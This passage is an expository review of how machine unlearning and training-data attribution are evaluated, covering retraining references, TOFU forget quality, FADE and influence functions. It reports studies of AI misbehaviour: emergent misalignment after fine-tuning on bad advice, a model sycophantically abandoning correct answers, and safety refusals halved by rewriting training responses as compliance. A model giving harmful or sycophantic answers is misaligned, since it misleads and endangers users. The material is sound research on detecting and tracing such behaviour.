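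A retain-only model isn't always what people want. It may invent an answer because it lacks the evidence in the forget set, or it may still reveal the information if the same facts appear in another document. Yoon and colleagues reply that unlearning is a claim about the influence of particular data, not a guarantee that the model will answer truthfully or stay silent. On their view, anyone who wants the model to abstain should ask for that as a separate policy. This position is consistent, but it limits what unlearning can offer. A person whose home address appears in two documents, and who requests the deletion of one, gains little from a model that perfectly matches its reference, because that model may still reveal the address.

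Triantafillou and colleagues use the words almost the opposite way round. They call matching a retain-only model "untraining", and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set contains only examples. If $F$ is the forget set and $F_{\text{full}}$ contains every training example of the behaviour, the two references are

$$\mathrm{Train}(D \setminus F) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Train}(D \setminus F_{\text{full}}).$$

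For instance, a model trained without two particular pictures of circles still recognises circles if it has seen many others, but a model trained without any circles may not. If the original model never memorised the two pictures, it already behaves like a model trained without them, so untraining them should change nothing. Unlearning the concept of circles could require a large change.

The choice between these references affects which methods work. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods designed for untraining worked when the forget set contained all the corrupted examples, but failed badly when it contained only some of them. Their definition of unlearning suits a developer who has a sample of hazardous documents and wants to remove the whole subject from the model, but it is hard to apply because the developer can seldom list everything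 in $F_{\text{full}}$. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that for a general ability, such as detecting edges in images, there may be no natural set of examples to leave out.

### Forget quality

TOFU, a benchmark for language models, contains 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10%. Training the retain-only model takes relatively little compute because they need to repeat only the fine-tuning. That model also lacks the facts to be unlearned, since pretraining could not have revealed them.

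The main score, *forget quality*, applies the retraining standard in two steps. The first is to calculate a *truth ratio* for each question $q$ in the forget set:

$$R(q) = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of similar but wrong answers. The exponents turn each answer's probability into an average per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. If the wrong answers average 0.1 per token and the correct one has 0.5, the ratio is 0.2. A model that cannot distinguish the correct answer from the wrong ones has a ratio of about 1.

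The second step compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the retain-only model's, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test measures the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the two models' shares of questions with ratios below the threshold. It then gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Forget quality is the base-10 logarithm of the p-value. The best possible score is 0, and a score of −5 means a p-value of one in 100,000. The number of questions limits how low the score can go. With 40 questions, which is 1% of TOFU, two sets of ratios that do not overlap give about −22.7.

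*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested the score on a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model was made to unlearn 1% of TOFU by gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the forget set's answers less likely. Forget quality rose from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still reproduced original answers word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

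The test used paraphrases of the answers the model had learned. Gradient ascent had made these paraphrases about as unlikely as they were for the retain-only model, but the original sentences remained very likely. When Cho and colleagues calculated forget quality with the original answers instead, it was −31.05. Forty truth ratios per model cannot produce a score that low, so the calculation must have included more values. This makes the exact size of the drop hard to interpret, so the recited answers are better evidence than the score.

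This model did not pass the benchmark either. Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05, or a forget quality below about −1.3, as evidence that two models differ, so a score of −5.03 is a clear failure. The score is misleading when researchers treat the improvement from −20.73 as a measure of how much the model has forgotten.

### Comparing everything the models might write

Adding more paraphrases would help only partly, because there are countless ways to word an answer. Cho and colleagues instead compare the answers that the models themselves produce. Their measure, *Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence* (FADE), is

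$$\mathrm{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_R}\left[\log\frac{p_R(x \mid c)}{p_U(x \mid c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_U}\left[\log\frac{p_U(x \mid c)}{p_R(x \mid c)}\right],$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $p_R$ gives the retain-only model's probabilities and $p_U$ the unlearned model's. The first term takes answers written by the retain-only model and measures how much less likely the unlearned model is to write them. The second term does the same in the other direction. Each is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the sum is zero only if the two models have the same distribution of answers. For language models, Cho and colleagues estimate it from 100 sampled answers per question.

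Suppose a prompt asks for the profession of an author's father. The retain-only model wrongly guesses "dermatologist" 90% of the time and declines to answer 10% of the time. If the unlearned model makes the same guess 10% of the time and declines 90% of the time, FADE between the two is about 3.5. For a second retain-only model that makes the guess 80% of the time and declines 20% of the time, FADE from the first would be only 0.08. All three models meet the outcome standard because none reveals the true answer, but the unlearned model clearly fails the retraining standard because it declines far more often than the retain-only models.

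The real models behaved similarly. When asked about one father's job, the retain-only models made plausible guesses, such as dermatologist or videographer. After gradient ascent, a model repeated the word "narratives". A model trained to prefer refusals often declined to answer, in words that a retain-only model would almost never use. None of the five methods tested on TOFU brought FADE as low as it is between two retain-only models.

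Results for image generators were more striking. Cho and colleagues used a benchmark of 50 artistic styles, in which the usual score is the share of images that a classifier no longer recognises as the erased style. These are the results for Monet:

| Model | Images not recognised as Monet | FADE from the retain-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0% | 84.4 |
| EDiff | 99% | 334.7 |
| ESD | 100% | 180.9 |
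| SalUn | 74% | 214.6 |
| SHS | 77% | 171.6 |
| Another retain-only model | 100% | 0.27 |

All four methods moved the model further from the reference, including the two with near-perfect erasure scores. When a prompt names a style missing from its training data, a retain-only model still produces images in a recognisable style, though the wrong one. Models unlearned with EDiff and ESD instead produce images with almost no style. This can defeat the purpose of a private deletion, because anyone who sees plain images in response to one artist's name can infer what the developer removed.

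The comparison has three weaknesses. Calculating exact probabilities is impractical for these generators, so Cho and colleagues approximate FADE from the models' errors in removing noise from images. Their retain-only models also lacked three artists' styles, whereas each unlearned model had to forget only one. Finally, although the reference was never trained on the benchmark's Monet images, all the models started from Stable Diffusion, whose pretraining data very probably included Monet's own paintings.

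FADE also does not show how a model differs from its reference. A model can have a large FADE value because it recites the forget set or because it writes nonsense, although a developer worried about weapons would accept nonsense on that subject. The image results show that these methods fail the retraining standard, but not that the models can still produce images in Monet's style.

### Which retrained model?

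Models retrained with different random seeds can give the same answer very different probabilities. For the question about the father's profession, three retain-only models gave "a professional videographer" probabilities of about 30%, 6% and 0.2%. An unlearned model cannot match all three, but every one that Cho and colleagues tested gave this answer a probability below one in a million, far below even the lowest of the three.

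Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) turned this idea into a formal test in *Erased, but Not Gone*. They removed one class of objects from a standard set of small photographs and trained ten image classifiers on the rest, each with a different seed. They then compared the classifiers' internal activations using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. On photographs of the missing class, pairs of these retrained models scored roughly 0.78 to 0.84. If an unlearned model's scores fall outside such a range, it differs from the retrained models by more than chance in training can explain.

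All seven unlearning methods fell outside the range of the retrained models on the forgotten class. One of them, SCRUB, had excellent outputs, with 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and 99% on the others. But its average similarity to the retrained models was 0.52, lower than the 0.58 of the original model, which had forgotten nothing. As a control, Yong and colleagues tested another retrained model that they had kept out of the reference population. The test did not flag it on five of six internal measures and was inconclusive on the sixth. The test can show that a model is inconsistent with retraining but not that it is equivalent, because a model inside the range may still differ in ways the test does not measure.

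Khan and colleagues found a similar mismatch between outputs and internals. They excluded models whose accuracy on retained questions had fallen below 70%. Of the remaining 170, 78% had accuracy scores closer to the retain-only model's than the original model's scores were, but 94% had activations that were further away.

Whether an internal mismatch matters depends on who will have access to the model. Two networks can give identical outputs despite different activations, and this difference doesn't affect someone who sees only the outputs. Hidden differences deserve more attention when a developer publishes the weights, because other people can often recover suppressed knowledge. However, in the experiments by Yong and colleagues, a mismatch did not reliably predict how easily further training would restore the forgotten class.

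Training order matters as well as the seed. Developers often train language models in stages, for example on instructions, then on specialist facts and then on safety. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on the same datasets in different orders and then put through the same unlearning procedure. They considered methods that use only the forget set, such as gradient ascent.

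A model with one parameter shows the problem. Let it predict $\theta x$ for an example whose true value is $y$, with error $(\theta x - y)^2$. Each step of gradient ascent increases the error:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + 2\eta x(\theta x - y),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If training in different orders has left two models with parameters that differ by $\Delta$, subtracting one update from the other removes $y$ and gives

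$$\Delta \leftarrow (1 + 2\eta x^2)\,\Delta.$$

The gap grows by the same factor at every step, so a factor of 1.1 makes it more than 100 times as large after 50 steps. Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear models with many parameters. The two models' predictions move apart without limit, so they cannot both stay close to those of a single retain-only model.

Gradient ascent would still fail in the long run if each model were compared with its own reference, retrained with that model's order of stages, because the two references stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep separating. But using separate references would weaken the evidence from short runs, which are what developers use in practice.

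In short runs on language models, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on four datasets, with a set of safety refusals placed first, second, third or last, and then unlearned the refusals. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of refusing by 14.9 when the refusals had come first and by 2.9 when they had come last. In the larger models, the change in mathematical accuracy differed by up to 20 percentage points between orders. These results show that the same procedure has different effects on models with different training histories. Yu and colleagues did not measure how far any model was from a retrained one, and their argument does not cover methods that also use the retain set.

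### What can an evaluator observe?

Even perfect deletion of a training example may be undetectable. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models on two image datasets and tried to detect the absence of single training examples. Retraining guaranteed that the examples were absent, but the test often missed this when it used the information available to the final classification layer. For 7.8% of the examples, the test worked only when it used more of the network's internal activations. For some others, every version of the test failed.

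An evaluator who sees no change after unlearning cannot conclude that the method failed. The example may have had so little influence that removing it changes almost nothing, in which case Triantafillou and colleagues would leave the model unchanged. Or the evaluator may be looking at the wrong outputs.

A toy task shows how an evaluator can miss a deletion by comparing the wrong outputs. Luo and colleagues built a training set from 16 colours and 16 shapes, with each of the 256 pairs appearing once, and trained models to reproduce the distribution. They then retrained without one pair, such as the red circle, and drew 1,020 outputs. An evaluator who counts colours and shapes separately expects about 60 red outputs instead of 64, a difference that random variation easily hides. An evaluator who counts pairs expects no red circles and about four of every other pair, so a count of zero is good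 evidence that the red circle was missing from training. Luo and colleagues required a test to flag a missing pair at least 90% of the time, and to falsely flag it no more than 5% of the time when any other pair was missing. Counting pairs met this requirement for all 256 pairs, while counting colours and shapes separately met it for none.

There is also a mathematical limit on how many deletions a compact test can tell apart. Suppose the evaluator summarises each comparison of models as $d$ numbers, and uses a weighted sum of them as the score for each of $n$ training examples. Let $C_{ij}$ be the score for example $j$ when example $i$ is missing. Ideally $C_{jj} = 1$ and all the other scores are zero. In practice, let the others be as large as $\rho$ in either direction. The matrix $C$ is the product of an $n \times d$ matrix and a $d \times n$ matrix, so its rank is at most $d$. The sum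 of its diagonal entries is $n$, and this sum cannot exceed the square root of the rank multiplied by the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Hence

$$n \le \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \ge \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho^2}.$$

The evaluator needs at least 91 numbers to distinguish 1,000 deletions with $\rho = 0.1$, and at least 1,000 numbers if $\rho = 0$. The bound applies only to weighted sums, so a more flexible test might need fewer.

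Partial deletion is even harder to rule out. Suppose a request covers two records, but the evaluator's score responds to the removal of only one of them. The score will look reliable if the evaluator checks it only against models that lack two unrelated records, but it fails on a model that lacks that one record and still contains the other. In another test on the toy task, Luo and colleagues examined whether a score for each of 120 two-record requests could keep its response to every other deletion below a quarter of its response to the right one. This was possible for all 120 requests when the comparisons involved only unrelated records, but for none after they replaced 28 of the 91 comparisons with partial deletions.

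They also used the toy task to assess unlearning methods. With the standard amount of unlearning, the best approximate method handled only 16.5% of requests on average in the 256-pair version. After more updates, five of 28 configurations handled every request. This is better than the paper's abstract suggests, because the abstract reports complete success only for retraining.

### Testing without a retrained model

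Because retraining takes a lot of compute, some researchers examine only the unlearned model for signs of training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, start from the idea that examples used together in training leave related traces. They randomly split a group of examples in half and measure the statistical dependence between the two halves' activations. In trained networks, this dependence tends to be higher for groups that were in the training data.

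The test compares the forget set's values with those of two groups, one known to be in the training data and one known to be outside it. If the forget set more closely resembles the outside group, the test counts it as forgotten. This method needs reference data instead of a reference model, and the choice of data matters. In one configuration, randomly chosen groups did not show the expected difference, so the test had no basis for judging the forget set.

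Zhang and colleagues first checked the method on image classifiers retrained without a tenth of their data. The method classified 87% of groups from the missing data as outside the training set. For models unlearned with Unroll, the figure was only 3%, which suggests that Unroll had removed very little. Yet a common privacy attack, which tries to tell whether an example was in the training data, had about the same success rate on these models as on the retrained ones.

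Forget-set accuracy was already a sign of a problem with Unroll, at 99.2% compared with 93.3% for the retrained models. But a method that trains on random labels was almost as far from retraining, at 98.6%, and the new test classified 84% of its groups as forgotten. At least one of the two measures must be a poor guide to what that model retains. The dependence score may also reflect how the activations cluster more than any link between particular examples, since the pairing between the halves is random. Zhang and colleagues add that it may respond to ordinary forgetting as well as to deliberate unlearning.

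### Models pretrained on filtered data

So far, all the retrained language models are references for fine-tuning. Repeating a large model's pretraining for each deletion request is usually infeasible. Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as a smaller retrained model or the last version saved before the model saw the forget set, and ask researchers to state what the substitute approximates. An earlier saved version also lacks everything else the model learned later.

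A developer can instead filter hazardous knowledge out of the data before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight language models. Filtering combines the two standards, because the developer pursues a particular outcome by never training on the material. The filtered model can also serve as a real reference for judging methods that try to remove the same knowledge after training.

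A model trained on filtered data is closer to the reference that Triantafillou and colleagues propose for unlearning a whole subject than to a retain-only model for a list of documents. How close depends on the filter. The same facts may appear in a research paper, a lecture and an exam, and a filter that catches only the paper leaves the others in the training data. A broader filter may also remove harmless chemistry, and an unlearned model that has kept that chemistry will then look wrong by comparison. The filtered and unfiltered models also need the same design and training procedure, or the comparison will include differences unrelated to the missing data.

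A filtered model would also show how much a model can work out from the remaining data. If the filtered model answers some dangerous questions correctly, an unlearned model that matches it will answer them too. A developer who wants to prevent this has to remove more knowledge than matching the filtered reference requires, and needs another way to decide when the model has forgotten enough.

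## Data attribution: deleting, replacing or rewriting a training example

Data attribution makes the same kind of comparison as unlearning, but to find which data a behaviour came from. Saying that a training example caused a behaviour means that a model trained on a different dataset would have behaved differently, and the conclusion can change with the choice of that dataset. It might leave out only that example, leave out everything resembling it, or keep the same examples with different labels.

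### Two copies of one memo

Suppose an office assistant's training data include two copies of a memo that gives the price of an unreleased product, and one copy is enough for the model to learn the price. Deleting either copy alone changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. An auditor who tests the copies one at a time will conclude that neither is responsible, although deleting both would prevent the model from learning the price.

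| Comparison | Credit to first copy | Credit to second copy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies, against the other copy alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One copy, against neither | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average over both orders of adding them | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The bottom row is a Shapley value, calculated for training examples instead of input features. It averages an example's effect over all the orders in which the examples could be added to the training set. Whichever copy is added first receives all the credit, so each receives half on average, and the credits add up to the effect of the pair.

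Exact copies are easy to find, but paraphrases, quotations and separate examples from which a model learns the same thing cause the same problem. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples begins to give harmful answers on other subjects, in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to standard test questions were misaligned. Deleting a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate, yet fine-tuning on only a random 5%, roughly 300 examples, produced a slightly higher rate. A small batch was therefore enough to produce the behaviour, though removing almost any one batch would not prevent it.

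The examples still differed in how much they contributed. When Paulo and colleagues deleted the fifth that influence functions ranked highest, the misalignment rate fell to about 40%, and when they deleted the lowest-ranked fifth, it rose to almost 55%. When they trained models on only a tenth of the data, the highest-ranked tenth produced a rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the lowest-ranked tenth about 20 points below. The ranking made more difference when models were trained only on the selected examples than when those examples were deleted, as one would expect if a model can learn much the same thing from many of them.

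### The reference inside an influence function

An influence function estimates the effect of a small change in one example's weight. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) showed that this method implies a reference dataset, even though it seems to require none.

Their result is easiest to see with the squared loss, $(f(x_i) - y_i)^2$, where $y_i$ is the label of training example $i$ and $f(x_i)$ is the trained model's prediction. The gradient of this loss is $2\,(f(x_i) - y_i)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$. Substituting it into the influence formula gives the estimated effect of the example on the test loss:

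$$\frac{2}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta f(x_i)\,\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big).$$

Now suppose that the example stays in the dataset but its label changes from some reference value $\bar y_i$ to the real value $y_i$. The change in the label shifts the gradient of the average training loss by $-\frac{2}{n}\nabla_\theta f(x_i)(y_i - \bar y_i)$. To return to a minimum, the parameters must move by $H^{-1}$ times the opposite amount. The test loss therefore changes by approximately

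$$\frac{2}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta f(x_i)\,\big(y_i - \bar y_i\big).$$

The two expressions are identical if $\bar y_i = f(x_i)$, so an influence function gives the same result as replacing each label with the model's own prediction. If the model already fits an example perfectly, the replacement label equals the original and the example's influence is always zero.

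Yang and colleagues extend the result to other losses, where the implied label is the one that makes the example's gradient zero. For the cross-entropy loss used to train language models, that label is the model's own predicted probabilities. A passage that a model has learned to predict with near certainty can therefore have an estimated influence near zero.

An influence of zero sometimes correctly estimates the effect of deleting an example. The earlier toy model learned 3, the mean of 1, 2 and 6. A fourth example with the value 3 would have no error and no influence, and deleting it would leave the mean at 3. But if a model's parameter starts at 0 and its only training example has the value 1, the model learns 1 and fits the example perfectly. The influence is again zero, even though the parameter would have stayed at 0 without the example. The influence function fails here because no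 other data determine the parameter. Large networks often fit most of their training data almost perfectly, so this failure may be common.

In an example from Yang and colleagues, a curve passes exactly through a training point A, which lies close to a test point B. Deleting A and retraining gives the same curve, because A's neighbours hold it in place, so A's measured influence on the prediction at B is zero. The zero correctly measures what A adds to its neighbours, and would be wrong only as a measure of A's share of what the model learned from the group. Yang and colleagues call the result counterintuitive because A and its neighbours jointly support the prediction at B.

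### A path between two datasets

Yang and colleagues' alternative, integrated influence, applies the idea of integrated gradients to the training set. It starts from a baseline dataset with the same inputs as the real one but different labels, $\bar y_i$, and moves every label in a straight line to its real value:

$$y_i(t) = t\,y_i + (1 - t)\,\bar y_i.$$

Each value of $t$ between 0 and 1 defines a dataset, and each dataset defines a trained model. A label's credit is the total change in test loss caused by its movement as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. As with integrated gradients, the credits sum to the difference between the two ends of the path, which here is the test loss of the model trained on the real data minus that of the model trained on the baseline data. Integrated gradients uses the same model along the whole path, but this method needs a new one at every point. To save time, Yang and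 colleagues use only a few points and briefly update the previous model at each one.

The toy model with the data 1, 2, 3 and 6 shows how much the baseline matters. In this table, the quantity to explain is the model's prediction, 3.

| Training example | Delete and retrain | Influence function | Path from labels of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.67 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.33 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
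| 6 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |

The influences sum to zero because the pulls of all the examples cancel at the minimum of the training loss. Replacing every label with the model's own prediction and retraining would produce the same model, so there would be no difference to divide among the examples. Influence functions therefore show which examples pull the prediction up or down from its current value. With a baseline of zeros, the credits instead show how the data moved the prediction from 0 to 3, and the example with the value 3 receives a quarter of the credit.

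Zeros are as arbitrary here as a black image is for a photograph. Yang and colleagues reject constant and random labels because these change the model so much that the path becomes long and the approximation poor. Instead, they choose a separate baseline for each test example, in two steps. They first alter the trained model so that it does badly on the test example while still fitting the training data:

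$$\theta' = \arg\min_\theta\; -L_{\text{test}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{train}}(\theta).$$

The number $\lambda$ controls how closely the altered model must keep to the training data. The method then uses this model's predictions on the training inputs as the baseline labels. The paper describes the first step as unlearning the test example, but the original model never trained on that example, so there is no retain-only model for the result to match.

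The baseline can also be a model that gives the label a higher probability, rather than a lower one. To find the images that supported the label "4" for a handwritten 4 that resembles a 9, Yang and colleagues started from a model that gave that label a lower probability. To find the images that opposed it, they started from a model that gave it a higher probability. The strongest opponents were all 9s that resembled 4s. Being able to choose the baseline this way is useful, but credits for different test examples may not be comparable, because each example has its own baseline.

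To evaluate the method, they retrained models on thousands of random subsets of the data and checked how well the credits predicted each model's test loss. On handwritten digits, all the rank correlations were weak, and integrated influence was only slightly ahead, at 0.16 compared with 0.14 for the next best method and 0.10 for influence functions. The gap was much larger in a linear regression with noisy training data and clean test data, at 0.77 against 0.42. The test uses deletion as its standard, so it cannot show that a path from altered labels is a better definition of an example's contribution.

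### This model or a typical one

Retrained models vary with the random seed, so *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "What if the example had been missing?" The question can be about how this particular model would have turned out without the example, or about how a newly trained model would turn out on average without it.

Let $f$ be the output of a model retrained on a reduced dataset, and let $\hat f$ be an attribution method's prediction of that output. Averaged over the randomness of training, the squared error is

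$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

A better method can reduce the first term to zero, but the second is variance from chance in training, which no method can predict from the data alone. Fixing the random choices removes this variance and makes a perfect prediction possible. The reference is then a run with the same starting weights and order of examples, but with the deleted example given a weight of zero.

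The effect of deleting an example on a particular model can differ from its average effect across random seeds. If deleting the example raises the loss by 0.3 with one seed and lowers it by 0.3 with another, the average effect is zero, even though deleting it changed the loss of both models. An average over many seeds describes the typical model but doesn't show what happened in any single run. Someone investigating an incident with a deployed model needs to know the effect on that model, while a developer deciding whether to include a dataset in the next model has more use for the average.

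Ilyas and Engstrom's method calculates how a particular trained model's output depends on the weight of each training example. It works backwards through every step of training, so it doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. When they dropped a random 1% of the data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters. Existing methods reached only 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on the language model.

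The method's accuracy fell as the share of deleted data rose to 20%, because it extrapolates linearly from the full dataset. The same extrapolation can fail for the two memos. If slightly reducing either copy's weight has no effect, the method predicts that deleting both will have no effect either. Random deletions seldom test this, because a random 1% of the data contains both copies only about once in 10,000 draws.

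The method also takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, for each output it explains. Influence functions remain the practical choice for very large models. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) applied them to a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

Checking such results against retraining is difficult at that scale. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DATE-LM* that even approximate versions of the leave-one-out test require hundreds of retrained models. Their benchmark instead uses practical tasks, such as finding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. No attribution method was best on every task, and simple classifiers sometimes did as well or better. But a method can find unsafe examples without measuring their effect on the model, so this benchmark cannot replace retraining.

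### Removing whole groups

Deleting related examples together deals with the memo problem, provided that the group includes them all. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, apply this idea to image generators, where an artist may want to know how much a style in the training data contributed to a picture. For each group $k$, the ideal reference is a model $\theta_{-k}$ retrained without it. The group's score for an image $x$ is

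$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x; \theta_{\text{full}}) - \mathrm{ELBO}(x; \theta_{-k}),$$

where the ELBO is a lower bound on the log-probability that a model assigns to the image. A positive score means that the group made the image more likely.

Retraining once per group is slow, so Murata and colleagues start from the full model and use unlearning to approximate each retrained model. For a generator trained on ten classes of small photographs, this took about 2 hours, compared with 208 for retraining. They then checked how often the two approaches gave the same class as the largest contributor to a generated image.

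| Method | Same top class as retraining |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with ReTrack | 72.7% |
| Adding up scores for single examples (DAS) | 71.6% |
| Visual similarity to each class | 66.2% |
| Unlearning with ESD | 61.9% |

One sum of single-example scores did almost as well as the best version of Murata and colleagues' method, although they argue that such scores cannot be added because the examples interact. Their argument is true in general, as the memos show, but in this case the choice of unlearning algorithm made a much bigger difference than summing the scores. An unlearned model that differs from the retrained one in the wrong ways gives the wrong attribution, so the difficulties of judging unlearning apply to this method too.

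In a test on 16 artistic styles, unlearning ranked the same style first as retraining did for 45.6% of images, compared with 33.8% for visual similarity. As in the Monet experiment, the reference was a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, which kept anything it had learned about the style in pretraining. Redundancy can also occur between groups. If two styles are nearly identical, removing one may have little effect because the model can learn the same features from the other.

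### Rewriting the answer

A training example for a language model usually consists of an instruction and a response. Researchers can therefore keep the instruction and rewrite the response, much as integrated influence keeps the inputs and changes the labels. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo and colleagues compared rewriting with deleting the example and with doubling its weight. They studied *abstention*, the tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer, in four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

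For each model, they ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples by estimated influence on abstention and took the top and bottom 1,600 (2.5% each). They then retrained the model with one set altered, keeping the data order the same. Deletion and doubling had weak, inconsistent effects. Neither reliably did better than the same change to random examples, and some changes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Varying the weight or the number of altered examples, from 800 to 3,200, did not produce a consistent pattern.

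Rewriting worked much better. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the responses to state that the model could not answer, abstention rose in all four models. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Examples predicted to raise abstention | Examples predicted to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
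| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Replacing the responses with expressions of willingness to comply instead reduced abstention. Altering more examples generally strengthened the effect in both directions. When abstention increased, the share of abstentions that were justified fell modestly. In OLMo2-7B, for instance, it fell from 77% to 71% or 68%, depending on which end of the ranking the rewritten examples came from.

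Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with safety refusals in OLMo2-7B. The next table shows the model's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. With the original data, the model scored 84.1%.

| Change to the selected examples | Predicted to promote refusal | Predicted to reduce refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 82.5% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Double the weight | 81.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
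| Rewrite as refusals | 85.9% | 83.8% | 84.4% |
| Rewrite as compliance | 41.6% | 58.4% | 63.1% |

Deleting random examples lowered the score slightly more than deleting either influential set, and doubling the weight of examples that should have promoted refusal also lowered it. These differences are small and could easily be noise. Rewriting the responses in top-ranked examples as compliance halved the score. Rewriting them as refusals raised the score only slightly on HarmBench, though by more on some other tests. It also made the model refuse far more harmless requests, lowering its score on an over-refusal test from 51.6% to 25.2%.

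These results do not establish that the original examples caused the behaviour. Rewriting an example amounts to deleting it and adding a new one. Let $\mathcal I(x, y)$ be the influence of an example with instruction $x$ and response $y$, and let $\tilde y$ be the new response. To a first approximation, the two interventions change the behaviour by

$$\text{deletion: } -\frac{1}{n}\,\mathcal I(x, y), \qquad \text{rewriting: } \frac{1}{n}\big[\mathcal I(x, \tilde y) - \mathcal I(x, y)\big].$$

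If deleting a training example has little effect but rewriting its response has a large one, most of the change must come from the new response. In the toy dataset 1, 2, 3 and 6, deleting the 3 leaves the mean at 3. Rewriting it as 30 raises the mean to 9.75, but that increase is due to the 30 and does not show that the original 3 had any effect on the mean.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat rewriting as a test of the influence estimate. They support the ranking by showing that rewriting the examples it selected usually had a larger effect than rewriting random ones. The comparison is fair, but it supports a different claim, that the ranking finds instructions where a new response will have a large effect. The selected instructions were often unanswerable questions themselves, so new refusals there may have generalised better to the test questions. When they instead selected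 examples by how strongly the model's activations represented unanswerability, rewriting them to discourage abstention worked about as well as it did with the influence ranking. Rewriting them to encourage abstention worked much less well, possibly because many already contained refusals.

The advantage of top-ranked examples over random ones also varied in the safety experiment, in which Luo and colleagues rewrote responses to comply with the prompts. On one set of jailbreak prompts, the safety score was 33.4% after they rewrote the top-ranked examples and 34.6% after they rewrote random ones. On another set, rewriting random examples lowered the score more. On both sets, the content of the new responses explains most of the effect.

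### When deletion does nothing

If an auditor deletes suspect data, retrains the model and finds the same behaviour, the rest of the training process is sufficient to produce it. The suspect data may be harmless, the model may have learned the same thing from both the suspect data and other examples, or it may have had the behaviour before fine-tuning. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee encountered this problem with several habits of a fine-tuned OLMo model, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the training examples with several attribution methods, but filtering out the highest-ranked ones had little effect on most of these habits.

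*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives a safety example in which the data as a whole clearly mattered. The rate at which OLMo-3-7B abandoned a correct answer when a user objected rose from 12% to 32% during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The training data contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user typically asked the model to add or update something it had missed.

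Blank and colleagues used an attribution method whose developers had removed 63% of a different unwanted behaviour by filtering out 30,000 examples. When Blank and colleagues removed as many as 60,000 examples, sycophancy hardly fell. About 75,000 randomly chosen examples were enough to produce the full effect, so more than 70% of the data could be removed without making a difference. An auditor who deleted any one of many large batches would have found no effect, although the dataset as a whole caused the increase in sycophancy.

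Two further tests can help an auditor interpret a null result. In the first, the auditor takes the model from before fine-tuning, trains it on the suspect data alone, and compares the result with training on a random batch of the same size. This shows whether the data are sufficient for the behaviour, and Paulo and colleagues found large differences this way that mostly did not appear with deletion. In the second, the auditor deletes progressively larger groups of similar examples, using random deletions of the same size as controls and several seeds for each. If the behaviour disappears only once the whole group is gone, redundancy is the likely explanation.

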